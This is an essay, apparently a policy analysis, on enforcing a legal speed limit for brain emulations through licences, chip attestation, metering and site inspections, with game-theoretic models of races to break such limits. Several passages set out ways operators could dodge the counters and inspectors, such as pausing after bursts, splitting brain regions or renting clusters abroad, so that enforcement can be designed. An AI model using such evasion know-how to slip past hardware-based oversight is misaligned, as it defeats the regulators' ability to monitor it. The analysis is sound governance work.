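Some operators, such as a power company under attack or a laboratory racing to identify a new virus, will have good reasons to exceed the limit. Regulators may also want fast emulations to examine other emulations' actions. Exempting regulators is the most awkward case because Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible in an emulation society, partly since leaders could run faster. A government that exempted itself might end up with the only fast emulations in the country.

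An agency that uses exceptions should therefore probably not have the power to grant them. Keep the Future Human describes a scheme in which an international agency could lower the computing ceiling to compensate for better algorithms, but would raise it only on evidence as strong as provable safety guarantees. A national law could be similarly cautious by requiring both a court and the regulator to approve each licence.

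Licences should set their length in subjective hours, even if they also carry calendar dates. At 1,000× human speed, a one-day licence covers 2.7 years of thought.

### A specimen offence

A short version of the rule, written for illustration, might read:

> 1. It is an offence to run an emulation so that it gains more than 66 seconds of subjective time in any 60 consecutive seconds, except under a licence that states the number of subjective hours allowed.
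> 2. "Emulation" means a program made from a scan of a particular person's brain, or trained to imitate such a program, that can converse or work as that person. The program need not be accurate.
> 3. Parts of one brain count as one emulation. Copies that pass memories directly to one another also count as one, and their subjective time is added together.

The 66-second limit is 1× speed plus a 10% tolerance, and the rule has no exemption for sleep, to keep it simple. The rule applies however accurate the emulation is, because an operator could otherwise escape it by arguing that its emulation was inaccurate. Similarly, Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for the properties that a model needs to count as an emulation at all, and they measure its faithfulness separately.

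This definition depends on where a program came from and how fast it runs. Other laws might depend on what a program can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a US bill of September 2026 that would ban AI systems able to match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A faithful emulation matches human performance even at 1×, so the bill would ban it at any speed if it counted as an AI system. The bill also covers systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach that level, and it punishes attempts to circumvent the ban with up to 20 years in prison. A speed law could copy the penalty for circumvention but could hardly copy the wording about easy modification, because changing one setting may be enough to speed up a lawful emulation from 1× to 5×.

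Suppose hackers attack a power grid, and the grid company runs its emulation at 5× for ten minutes to shut them out. The emulation runs through 300 subjective seconds each minute, and the rule allows 66, so the company commits an offence unless it has a licence. Applying for one during the attack would take too long, so the company would need to hold one in advance, for perhaps ten subjective hours a year. Responding to the attack would use 50 minutes of that allowance. At 1,000× the whole allowance would run out after 36 seconds, which gives the company a reason to run the emulation no faster than it must. The company could still invent an emergency to beat a rival to a patent, but the licence would limit it to ten subjective hours a year.

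Suppose an operator runs the visual cortex, the hippocampus and the other regions of one brain as separate programs at 5×, and argues that none of them is a person. Clause 3 treats them as one emulation, so the operator is guilty. Ten copies that divide a job at 1× are ten emulations, and the rule allows them. Copies that share their thoughts are harder to classify. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. Ten copies that passed on all their memories this way might work much like one mind with ten times the experience, so clause 3 adds up their time, which comes to 600 seconds in each minute. An operator could probably avoid this by having the copies send each other very long, detailed messages instead.

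The most troublesome case is the compressed imitation, where an operator trains a neural network to imitate an emulation and runs the network at what looks like 1,000×. Clause 2 covers the network even if it copies only the emulation's outputs, because it was derived from an emulation. Proposed AI rules also consider which model another was derived from. *Keep the Future Human* would count the compute used to train a large model towards the total for a smaller model distilled from it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed, classed a lightly modified model as a "derivative" of the original.

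Proving the speed would be difficult, however, because the network may have no steps of brain time to count. Prosecutors would then have to infer its subjective time from its work, for example by showing that it wrote in one minute what took the original person an hour. But ordinary language models also write much faster than people, and few people would accept that as a measure of what the models experience. The operator could also train a general-purpose assistant on many sources, including 10,000 hours of one emulation's work, and deny that it imitates anybody. If the law covered every model trained partly on emulations' work, it might soon cover most AI. Limiting it to deliberate imitations would give operators a strong reason to mix in other data.

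## Enforcing the limit through computing hardware

To enforce the specimen offence, a regulator would have to find every emulation and get a trustworthy reading of its speed at least once a minute. Nearly all the published work that could help is about controlling AI through the chips it runs on. That work focuses mostly on how much computing goes into training a model, whereas a speed limit concerns how fast a finished program runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware controls and finds no comprehensive framework for governing the computing used to run models. Applying this work to emulations therefore requires a good deal of extrapolation.

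### Why regulators would start with the chips

Aguirre gives the basic reason for enforcing limits through hardware in *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human. Software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can change instantly, and none of this is true of hardware. Even an emulation of one to three petabytes could be sent over a 100-gigabit connection in about one to three days, and whoever received it could run it wherever there were enough chips.

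Getting enough chips is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 20,000 needed for one detailed emulation would cost about $625 million. The chips also come from very few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory those processors use. Since memory determines how many chips a detailed emulation needs, the three memory makers would be especially useful to monitor.

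### What each control can show about speed

A chip register would give every chip an identity and record its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. To check the location, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years. H100 chips already have secure hardware that could sign the replies. The method fails if somebody extracts a chip's private key, because other chips could then answer in its place (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

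In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify that exported AI chips had not been moved to a forbidden location. Congress had not passed it by late November 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could track the chips. Even if they can, a register with location checks only shows the regulator which buildings could hold an emulation, not how fast the emulation runs.

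Aguirre also proposes that each chip enforce a list of the other chips it may connect to. This caps the size of a cluster, and Aguirre suggests it as one way to limit speed. It would do little to slow a detailed emulation, which needs 20,000 chips at both 1× and 5×. Slowing the connections looks more promising. The 2025 text of *An International Agreement* provides for restrictions on bandwidth and latency between chips, to separate permitted uses of AI from prohibited training. At 1×, each step of the emulation lasts 100 microseconds, and neuron computation takes 11 of them. If the network forced every exchange between chips to take the other 89, the emulation could not run faster than 1×.

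That works only if the chips exchange data after every step. If the operator rewrote the program to exchange data every ten steps, one millisecond of brain time would take 199 microseconds and the emulation would run at about 5× again. The regulator would therefore have to understand the program to choose the delay. Ansari rates connection limits built into chips as speculative, partly because AI developers are learning to train over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. This objection is weaker for emulations, because a detailed emulation can't wait long between exchanges without slowing down.

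A metered licence lets a chip run only while it holds a signed permission with a usage budget and an expiry date. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits on the chip each track an allowance that falls with use, and each shuts down its part of the chip when its allowance runs out. A design from the research organisation RAND would instead cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. This design resembles a scheme in which Intel charges customers to unlock processor features.

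*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, points out that the budget must be in a unit that hardware can count, such as operations or running time. The regulator would therefore have to convert subjective time into such a unit. Simulating the neurons of a five-compartment emulation takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per subjective second. A one-day licence for 1× would cover 86,400 times that number, and an emulation running at 5× would use it up in 4.8 hours. Such a licence limits only average speed over its term. Enforcing the 60-second rule would require the operator to renew the licence every minute, or the chip to refill the allowance at a fixed rate. Like Aguirre's ceiling on computing rate, the budget would allow higher speeds as software improved, unless the regulator kept lowering it.

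Attestation comes closest to measuring speed directly. A chip cryptographically signs a statement about what it is running and how fast. For an emulation, the chip would need to identify the simulation program, count its steps and record the time from a clock that the operator can't adjust. If each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds, an emulation running at 1× completes 600,000 steps a minute. The simulation code would stay the same while the emulation's memories changed, so the regulator could examine the code once and accept the same digital fingerprint for months.

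Some of this technology already exists. H100s have keys fused in at manufacture, accept only signed firmware, and can report on their own state, which is called attestation. But these features were designed to protect cloud customers from one another, and Ansari reports that the chips' secure mode doesn't yet cover jobs spread across several chips, let alone 20,000. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) names systems from Intel, AMD and ARM as the most mature forms of attestation suitable for AI agents, but warns that it isn't enough to know that an agent is running on verified hardware. The regulator would also have to know that a program was an emulation.

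Aguirre's list includes an entry called "Speed limit", in which a governor (whoever controls the chip's permissions) would prevent a model from running faster than a set rate. The entry is two sentences long, and the only means of enforcement it mentions are connection lists and "more sophisticated means". None of Ansari's 20 controls is a limit of this kind, and Koopmanschap and Barten find caps on a chip's rate of computation in only two of the eight treaty proposals they compare. One possible design would hold back each step of an approved program until enough clock time had passed. The "guarantee processor" that some researchers have proposed could do this. It is a separate processor that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor everything the chip does.

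| Control | What it tells or enforces | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip | Near-term |
| Location check | Where a chip is | Near-term in software |
| Connection list | The largest possible cluster | Speculative when built into chips |
| Metered licence | Operations used during its term | Proposed, with no working prototype |
| Attestation | The program and, with a step counter, its speed | Commercial versions exist, but not for this purpose |
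| Explicit speed limit | A maximum speed | Proposed in outline |

Ansari uses "near-term" to mean that the work requires engineering but no fundamental research. Cruder methods, such as physical inspection, power metering and cloud companies' billing records, are usable today. For metering on the chip, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, and another four years before enough chips have it. Retrofitted enclosures might be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests they would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit, at least for checking location.

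Those delays matter less for emulations, which may be decades away. But Ansari also warns that hardware controls depend on the concentration of chipmaking, which may not last. A speed limit would probably have to rely on controls that governments had already imposed because of AI.

### Tampering by the owner

All of these controls sit in a machine owned by the person they restrain. Ansari distinguishes between kinds of attacker. An ordinary company would mostly look for weaknesses in the firmware or licensing software, which existing techniques can make difficult. A well-funded criminal group might physically attack some chips. A government with a specialised laboratory could open up chips and alter them one at a time, but doing this to thousands would be prohibitively expensive. That helps protect a law on detailed emulations, since each emulation needs 20,000 chips. A government could do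 more damage by corrupting the chip design before manufacturing begins.

Ansari concludes that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, takes a similar approach.

The cryptography is a separate weakness, because licences, location checks and attestations all rely on digital signatures. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) mentions that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. Some security hardware can't switch to a new cryptographic method, so if its signature scheme fails, the regulator can't trust its reports until the hardware is replaced.

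### Inspecting a site with 50 emulations

Suppose a company declares that it runs 50 detailed emulations at 1×. These emulations would need a million H100-equivalents by the central figure in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, or about a twentieth of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. To check whether the emulations are actually running at 5×, inspectors can compare several records, shown below with the values they should expect. The power figures include only neuron computation and assume, for illustration, that a chip draws 100 watts while waiting and 700 watts while computing.

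| Record | 50 emulations at 1× | 50 emulations at 5× |
|---|---|---|
| Registered chips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Steps per emulation per day | 864 million | 4.3 billion |
| Neuron operations at the site per day | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Average power drawn by the chips | 170 megawatts | 430 megawatts |
| Subjective time between monthly visits | 30 days | 150 days |

Counting chips doesn't show how fast an emulation is running. Each emulation needs 20,000 chips to hold it in memory, so the company can raise its speed to 5× without buying more. The count doesn't establish how many emulations there are either, because estimates of the chips needed for one range from 10,000 to 40,000. A million chips could hold from 25 to 100 emulations. Counting chips would work better for a heavily compressed emulation, which might need eight H100s at 1× and 40 at 5×.

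Power use is more informative, but it rises only about two and a half times when speed rises fivefold, because chips use electricity even while waiting. A high reading could also have a legitimate cause, such as other work on the same chips.

The clearest sign of cheating would be a mismatch between the step logs and the licence meters. Suppose the logs record the expected 864 million steps per emulation per day, but the meters record 6.4 × 10²⁴ neuron operations across the site, five times what those steps require. Either the chips ran more emulation steps than the company declared, or they also did other work. The company might say that it was training an AI model when the chips were otherwise idle. But the emulations already fill most of the chips' memory, so a second large job would hardly fit, and the inspectors could ask to see its results.

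Inspectors should first calibrate the meters by running the company's own program at a known speed and recording what it uses. The online estimate's optimistic and pessimistic figures for event-driven emulations differ by about a factor of three, so an inspector who assumed the high figure for a site that needed only the low one could miss an emulation running at 3×.

A company can break the limit without changing its site's daily totals. If all 50 emulations ran at 5× for 4.8 hours and then paused until the next day, the day's steps, operations and average power would be the same as at 1×. If ten emulations ran at 5× while the other 40 were paused, the site's totals and average power would look normal at every moment. To catch both tricks, inspectors need separate readings for each emulation at least once a minute. Each emulation's step count should rise by 600,000 a minute, but at 5× it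 would rise by three million. Anything above 660,000 exceeds the 10% tolerance.

Relying on inspection visits would also be a mistake. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises that bill for allowing "periodic" audits, because a company that knows the date can move chips out of the building beforehand. Even a surprise visit may come too late to catch a speed violation, since an operator can change a setting while the inspectors are still at the front gate. The counters therefore have to record continuously, and inspectors should use their visits to check them.

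Inspectors would also want evidence from outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network traffic and keeps a record for later checks, so that two rival countries could both trust the result. The device exists only as a schematic design. At a site with emulations, the record might show an emulated person getting through an hour of live video in 12 minutes. It would reveal less about an emulation living in a virtual world inside the same cluster.

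Inspectors could also ask the emulations how long it had been since the last visit. The company might have coached them or edited their memories, but it would have to do so for all 50 without a mistake.

### Secure computing time and open development

Long before these proposals, Eckersley and Sandberg argued that the danger from emulation depends heavily on who wins contests in computer security. If owners can keep control of their processors' time, which they describe as a property right in CPU cycles, emulation looks comparatively safe. If processor time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states.

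A speed limit needs this kind of security because someone who breaks into a data centre could run an emulation at any speed under the owner's licence. But Eckersley and Sandberg were concerned with protecting owners from thieves, and a speed limit also has to restrain the owner. Perfect protection for the owner would keep out the regulator too, unless the chips sent out readings that the owner couldn't alter.

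The threat from stolen computing time depends on the size of the emulation. To run a detailed one, a thief would have to take over 20,000 closely connected chips, which together rent for about $40,000 an hour, and the owner would probably notice. Combining small amounts of time from computers in different cities wouldn't work well either, because even at 1×, a signal moving at half the speed of light covers only about 15 kilometres during one step. A compressed emulation that ran on a single eight-chip server would be much easier to hide on somebody else's machines.

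Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same test to open development. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the methods and source code makes emulation safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. They tentatively favour the first view and recommend open science and free software. Openness would also make a speed limit easier to enforce. If everyone used a public simulation program, inspectors in any country could check how much brain time one step covered, and an unfamiliar fingerprint would stand out. But anyone with unregistered chips could use the program too.

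*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different objection to openness. Researchers must produce partial emulations before they can produce a complete one, and the partial ones could give AI developers dangerous capabilities. Securing the computers that eventually run emulations would not reduce this risk. The risk is a reason to be careful about publishing brain research early on, even for someone who wants the finished simulation program to be public.

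### Hidden chips and smuggled chips

The example inspection depends entirely on the company declaring the site. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three parts: monitoring known chips, keeping track of new ones, and finding those already hidden. They think the last is the most likely to fail. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Much of the remainder could probably be traced with more work, but Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would still be missing. If somebody could bring those chips together, they would be enough for about 50 detailed emulations.

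Chips gathered at one site would be easier to detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one open-source test, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A detailed emulation running on 20,000 chips would use about twice that much power. This is fairly encouraging, but the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

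There is better evidence about whether governments can control where chips go, and it isn't encouraging. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, Huang said that Nvidia had introduced a system, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

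McGuire, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, complains that after the hearings nobody outside Nvidia knew how many chips had reached China. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips there. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then obtained financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang testified that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips to China.

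If the suspicions are right, the chips went to a company that qualified on paper, so nobody had to break any security hardware. The sums are also a reason not to rely on cost, because at $625 million per emulation, a few billion dollars would buy enough hardware for several. Still, the case doesn't show that location checks would fail, since the law did not require the chips to have them.

Some users don't need to move the chips because they can use them remotely. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would not detect this, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be. In November 2026 the US government began to require licences for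 exports to those three countries, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, and barred China from renting large quantities of chips that it was not allowed to buy. A speed law would need a similar rule. Otherwise a company could run its emulations at 1× at home and at 5× on a cluster rented in a country with no limit.

A country could punish the company for doing so under its own law, but it couldn't send inspectors to the foreign site. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would move AI chips into monitored facilities and prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Other countries would receive access to computing if they joined and face sanctions if they didn't. The treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, and the political will for it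 doesn't yet exist. Its verification system could also help enforce a speed limit, but inspectors would have to leave the emulations running and trust their counters. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort, cutting the power to a building, is technically simpler, but it would also stop every lawful emulation inside.

### When emulations need less hardware

The limit looks easier to enforce for detailed emulations than for compressed ones. If a compressed emulation needs only about eight H100s to run at 1×, how easily its operator can hide it depends on how fast they want it to run.

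| H100-equivalents | Approximate top speed of a compressed emulation | How the site would look |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2× | A pair of ordinary servers |
| 100 | 12× | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 125× | Rooftop cooling like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 1,250× | Large cooling plant, visible from satellites |

These speeds assume that the chips can communicate with each other fast enough. If they can, an operator could run an emulation at twice human speed without crossing the 16-chip threshold in Scher and colleagues' treaty, which is already much stricter than any existing law. Satellites would reliably detect only emulations running at more than 1,000× human speed. Power records wouldn't identify the slower ones, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a container of 100 chips.

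Even detailed emulations would become easier to hide as hardware improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of AI performance fell by about 30% a year. If the cluster for one emulation got cheaper at that rate, its cost would fall from $625 million to about $3 million in 15 years. A limit that depended on finding large buildings would by then be mostly ineffective. To keep the limit effective that long, a legislature would have to require manufacturers to build the counters into every capable chip. Tracking new chips from the factory is also the part of the problem that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain manageable as the hardware needed shrinks. The requirement would do little about chips sold before it took effect.

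### Privacy and surveillance

Controls like these would give governments a lot of information and power. Ansari reports worries about personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and governments misusing a chip register against their own citizens. Countries that import chips may also refuse to buy machines that a foreign power can switch off. Ansari considers complete privacy and complete verification incompatible. Scher and colleagues, who favour strict monitoring, admit that their proposed treaty could expose sensitive information and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

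Hardware controls carry greater risks for emulations than for AI models. A full record of the chips' activity would be a recording of someone's brain, and an inspector with the right software might be able to read memories or private thoughts from it. A licence that stops an AI model when it expires would stop a person if applied to an emulation, so a safer design would let the emulation keep running at or below 1× after expiry.

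Aguirre responds to the privacy objection by arguing that monitoring can be narrow. Only a few large companies would be involved, the chips could report measurements without giving access to data or models, and anyone could inspect the monitoring software to confirm that it recorded nothing else. Several governors could also share control, and a licence would be valid only if enough of them signed it.

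This reply works quite well for a speed limit. The regulator needs to know which simulation program is running, how many steps each emulation takes in a minute, and what the time is. None of this reveals what anyone is thinking, and if the rule has no sleep exemption, inspectors have no reason to look at brain activity. Readings taken every minute would still show when each person was running or paused, so the law should restrict who may see the readings and how long the regulator keeps them.

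Aguirre's point about the small number of companies holds only while an emulation needs a large cluster. Once a few servers can run one, the regulator would have to monitor universities, hospitals, small businesses and perhaps eventually private homes to enforce the same limit.

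## Economic and competitive pressure to break the limit

People will try harder to evade the step counters and inspectors when they could gain more from running emulations faster. The gain depends on what work an emulation does, how its cost changes with speed, and what its operator's rivals are doing.

### Who would want a faster emulation

Keith Henson's argument for an unlimited race, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, rests on sexual attraction. People find intelligence attractive, so uploads would keep speeding up to think faster than whoever they hoped to impress. Hanson rejects this and treats speed as something people buy when it is worth the price. He lists seven factors in the demand for it:

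1. Someone who controls a physical system needs reactions about as quick as its fastest natural movements, and gains little from quicker ones.
2. Emulations that talk often do better at matching speeds, so speeds tend to cluster. Those who deal with humans stay near human speed.
3. Above some speed, signal delays make conversation awkward, and that speed is lower when the speakers are further apart.
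4. Speed is worth buying when a project would otherwise take a large part of the time in which the economy doubles, or when somebody else is racing to finish the same thing.
5. In an important negotiation or argument, a faster mind can out-think the other side. Hanson therefore expects leaders to run faster than the people below them.
6. When two tasks have to fit together closely, one fast emulation can do both, instead of two slower ones who keep having to confer.
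7. Fast sleep and leisure shorten the time a worker is away.

The first three often limit how fast an emulation can usefully run. An emulation that sells insurance to humans has little reason to exceed 1×, so a legal limit would cost its employer almost nothing.

In negotiation, much of the gain from faster thinking comes from the other side's loss. If one company's negotiator has a hundred hours to think about an offer overnight, the other company wants the same, and once both have it, neither is much better off. A speed limit that bound both companies would save them the expense of competing on speed, and some companies might lobby for one.

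A speed limit would remove a useful way to coordinate large jobs, which is to have one mind do all the work. Hanson thinks it would be tempting to have one very fast emulation write every part of a large, intricate program, or fill the top thousand management posts in a big organisation. At ordinary human speed, a thousand copies would have to do those jobs and hold meetings to coordinate. Hanson also expects fast emulations to be richer, partly because they would have some choice in how they used their time, and that time would be worth more. If so, the emulations with the most to gain from speed would also be best able to pay for lawyers and lobbyists to remove the limit.

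### The price of a subjective hour

Running an emulation faster raises the cost of computing power but, as AI Impacts noted, hardly changes the cost of memory. Let *M* be the cost of memory per clock hour, *C* the cost of computing per clock hour at 1×, and *s* the speed-up factor. A clock hour then costs *M* + *Cs*, and a subjective hour costs *M*/*s* + *C*.

If computing is the main cost, as Hanson assumes, *M* hardly matters and a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed. Ten thousand hours of thinking would then cost about the same at either speed, but would take nearly 14 months at 1× and about four days at 100×. The only disadvantage of the limit for the operator would be the delay, which may matter little to a historian but may ruin a company with a competitor.

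If memory fixes the amount of hardware, the limit also raises the price. The table uses the rent of $40,000 per clock hour from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*

| Speed-up factor | Cost per subjective hour | Cost of 10,000 subjective hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | $40,000 | $400 million |
| 2× | $20,000 | $200 million |
| 5× | $8,000 | $80 million |

A 1× limit therefore makes the same work five times as expensive. The dollar figures are uncertain, since an emulation might need half as many chips or twice as many, but the ratio would stay the same as long as the cluster could reach 5× without more hardware. Electricity changes the ratio very little. On the earlier power figures for the site with 50 emulations, running one emulation at 5× instead of 1× takes about five more megawatts, which costs roughly $500 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

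An operator who secretly ran a detailed emulation at 5× would get four extra subjective hours every clock hour. Buying those hours lawfully would cost $160,000 per clock hour, or about $3.8 million a day, so a $10 million fine would offset less than three days of savings. This assumes the operator would otherwise have paid the lawful price, which may be rare.

### Work that copies cannot share out

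An operator can make up for some of the lost speed by running copies, but how much depends on how far the work can be divided. Suppose a project would take one mind ten years at 1×. One-fifth of the work is strictly sequential, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before, and copies can divide the rest perfectly.

| Who does the work | Sequential part | Divisible part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
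| One mind at 1× | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| 100 copies at 1× | 2 years | 0.08 years | 2.08 years |
| A million copies at 1× | 2 years | Almost none | 2 years |
| One mind at 5× | 0.4 years | 1.6 years | 2 years |
| 100 copies at 5× | 0.4 years | 0.016 years | 0.42 years |
| One mind at 100× | 0.02 years | 0.08 years | 0.1 years |

Copies running at 1× cannot finish the project in less than two years, however many there are. A single mind at 5× finishes slightly sooner than a hundred copies at the legal speed, and it does so for a fifth of the cost if memory determines how much hardware is needed. An operator that already has many copies gains the most from breaking the limit. If two companies each put a hundred copies on the project and one secretly ran its copies at 5×, it would finish 20 months before the other.

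The calculation overstates how well the copies would do because it ignores the time they would spend briefing one another and combining their results. It also overstates how well the fast mind would do, because it assumes that one person can do every part of the job and that running at 100× is possible, which it probably isn't on present chips.

The result also depends heavily on how much of the project must be done in sequence. If only 1% were sequential, a hundred copies at 1× would need 0.2 years, not much longer than the single mind at 100×. If the sequential fifth consisted of waiting for laboratory mice to grow old, the fast mind would take as long as the hundred copies. The temptation to break the limit is therefore greatest in work that requires long chains of reasoning and little physical experiment, such as mathematics, chip design and legal strategy.

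### The 2008 argument over the first emulations

The value of finishing 20 months early depends on what the winner gets. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the fullest argument about this for emulations, which took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller also took part.

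Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He could think of few ways to build one, so he thought rivals could quickly copy a successful method, and he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. Regulatory approval and reorganisation would then delay sales by months or years. The leader might make trillions of dollars, but Hanson saw no way for it to take over the world without a powerful cartel or a strong world government.

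Shulman thought that the lead would be self-reinforcing. Once an emulated engineer cost less than a human one, the project could expand its staff by adding computers. In his notation, *s* is the stock of knowledge about emulation, measured in researcher-years, *h* is the project's hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate *h* × *e*, and *e* rises as knowledge grows. For example, if the hardware runs 1,000 researchers at the start and every 1,000 researcher-years of work doubles *e*, the first doubling takes about 8.7 months, the second 4.3 and the third 2.2. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, the doublings get slower instead. Nobody in the debate could show which would happen.

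Hanson objected that an advantage in making emulations doesn't necessarily bring an advantage in making cheaper ones. The leader would give up the wages its emulations could earn elsewhere if it used them for research, and anyone else with money could fund research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader pays less for its researchers than everyone else does. Miller said a promising second-placed company could borrow what it needed. Shulman agreed, but only if lenders could expect repayment and no government seized the technology, and he thought a government almost certainly would.

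Shulman's feedback would still work under a speed limit, since a thousand researchers at 1× add as many researcher-years as one at 1,000×. But the limit would remove a shortcut he relied on, in which an emulation studies an unfamiliar field at high speed and the project then copies the trained version. Four years of study take a day and a half at 1,000× but the full four years at 1×, however many copies the project makes afterwards.

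The disagreement matters more for enforcement. If Hanson was right, many competitors would each be seeking a lead of about a year, and courts could still fine those that broke the limit. If Shulman was right, fines would have little effect. He noted that lenders could no longer use the law to make a runaway winner repay them, and a regulator would be equally unable to collect a fine. Regulators would then have to prevent violations in advance. Hanson's scenario also left out other forms of machine intelligence. In a world that already has powerful AI, the first emulations would probably add less to anybody's lead, which favours Hanson's milder picture.

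### The race as a game

Miller suspected that the American and Chinese militaries would fall into a prisoner's dilemma. Both might prefer that everyone slow down for safety, but each would be better off taking large risks to win, whatever the other did. Hanson replied that there need not be a race, and that people who assume a total war can cause one.

Which of them is right depends on the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two players each develop AI either safely or unsafely, and an unsafe player may lose everything. The game's payoffs can also illustrate a speed limit if *p* is the chance that regulators catch a violator and confiscate all its gains. Each cell shows the first player's payoff.

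| First player | Rival obeys | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 59 | 5.4 |
| Breaks the limit | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

Four situations follow as *p* rises:

- Below about 13%, both players break the limit, and both are better off than if both had obeyed.
- Between 13% and 51.5%, Miller's dilemma holds. Both would do better if both obeyed, but each gains by breaking the limit.
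- Between 51.5% and 92%, a player does best to obey if the rival obeys, and to break the limit if the rival breaks it.
- Above 92%, obeying is best whatever the rival does.

In the third range, the outcome depends on whether each player trusts the other to obey. A player who thinks the rival is equally likely to obey or cheat should cheat if *p* is below about 66% and obey if it is higher. A regulator could therefore make a mediocre inspection system work by convincing each company that the others are complying. The exact percentages come from one invented game and wouldn't carry over to a real industry.

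*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with more teams. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a precaution level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

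Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting precaution slightly, a team raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ* per unit cut, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full precaution if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* at 1, so that the largest possible difference in capability counts for as much as dropping all precautions, the chance of disaster is:

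| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Keeping to a speed limit is a precaution of this sort, since it lowers a team's chance of finishing first. The model leaves out inspectors and penalties, and each team chooses only once. Still, it suggests that compliance would be easier with fewer competitors and less to lose from coming second.

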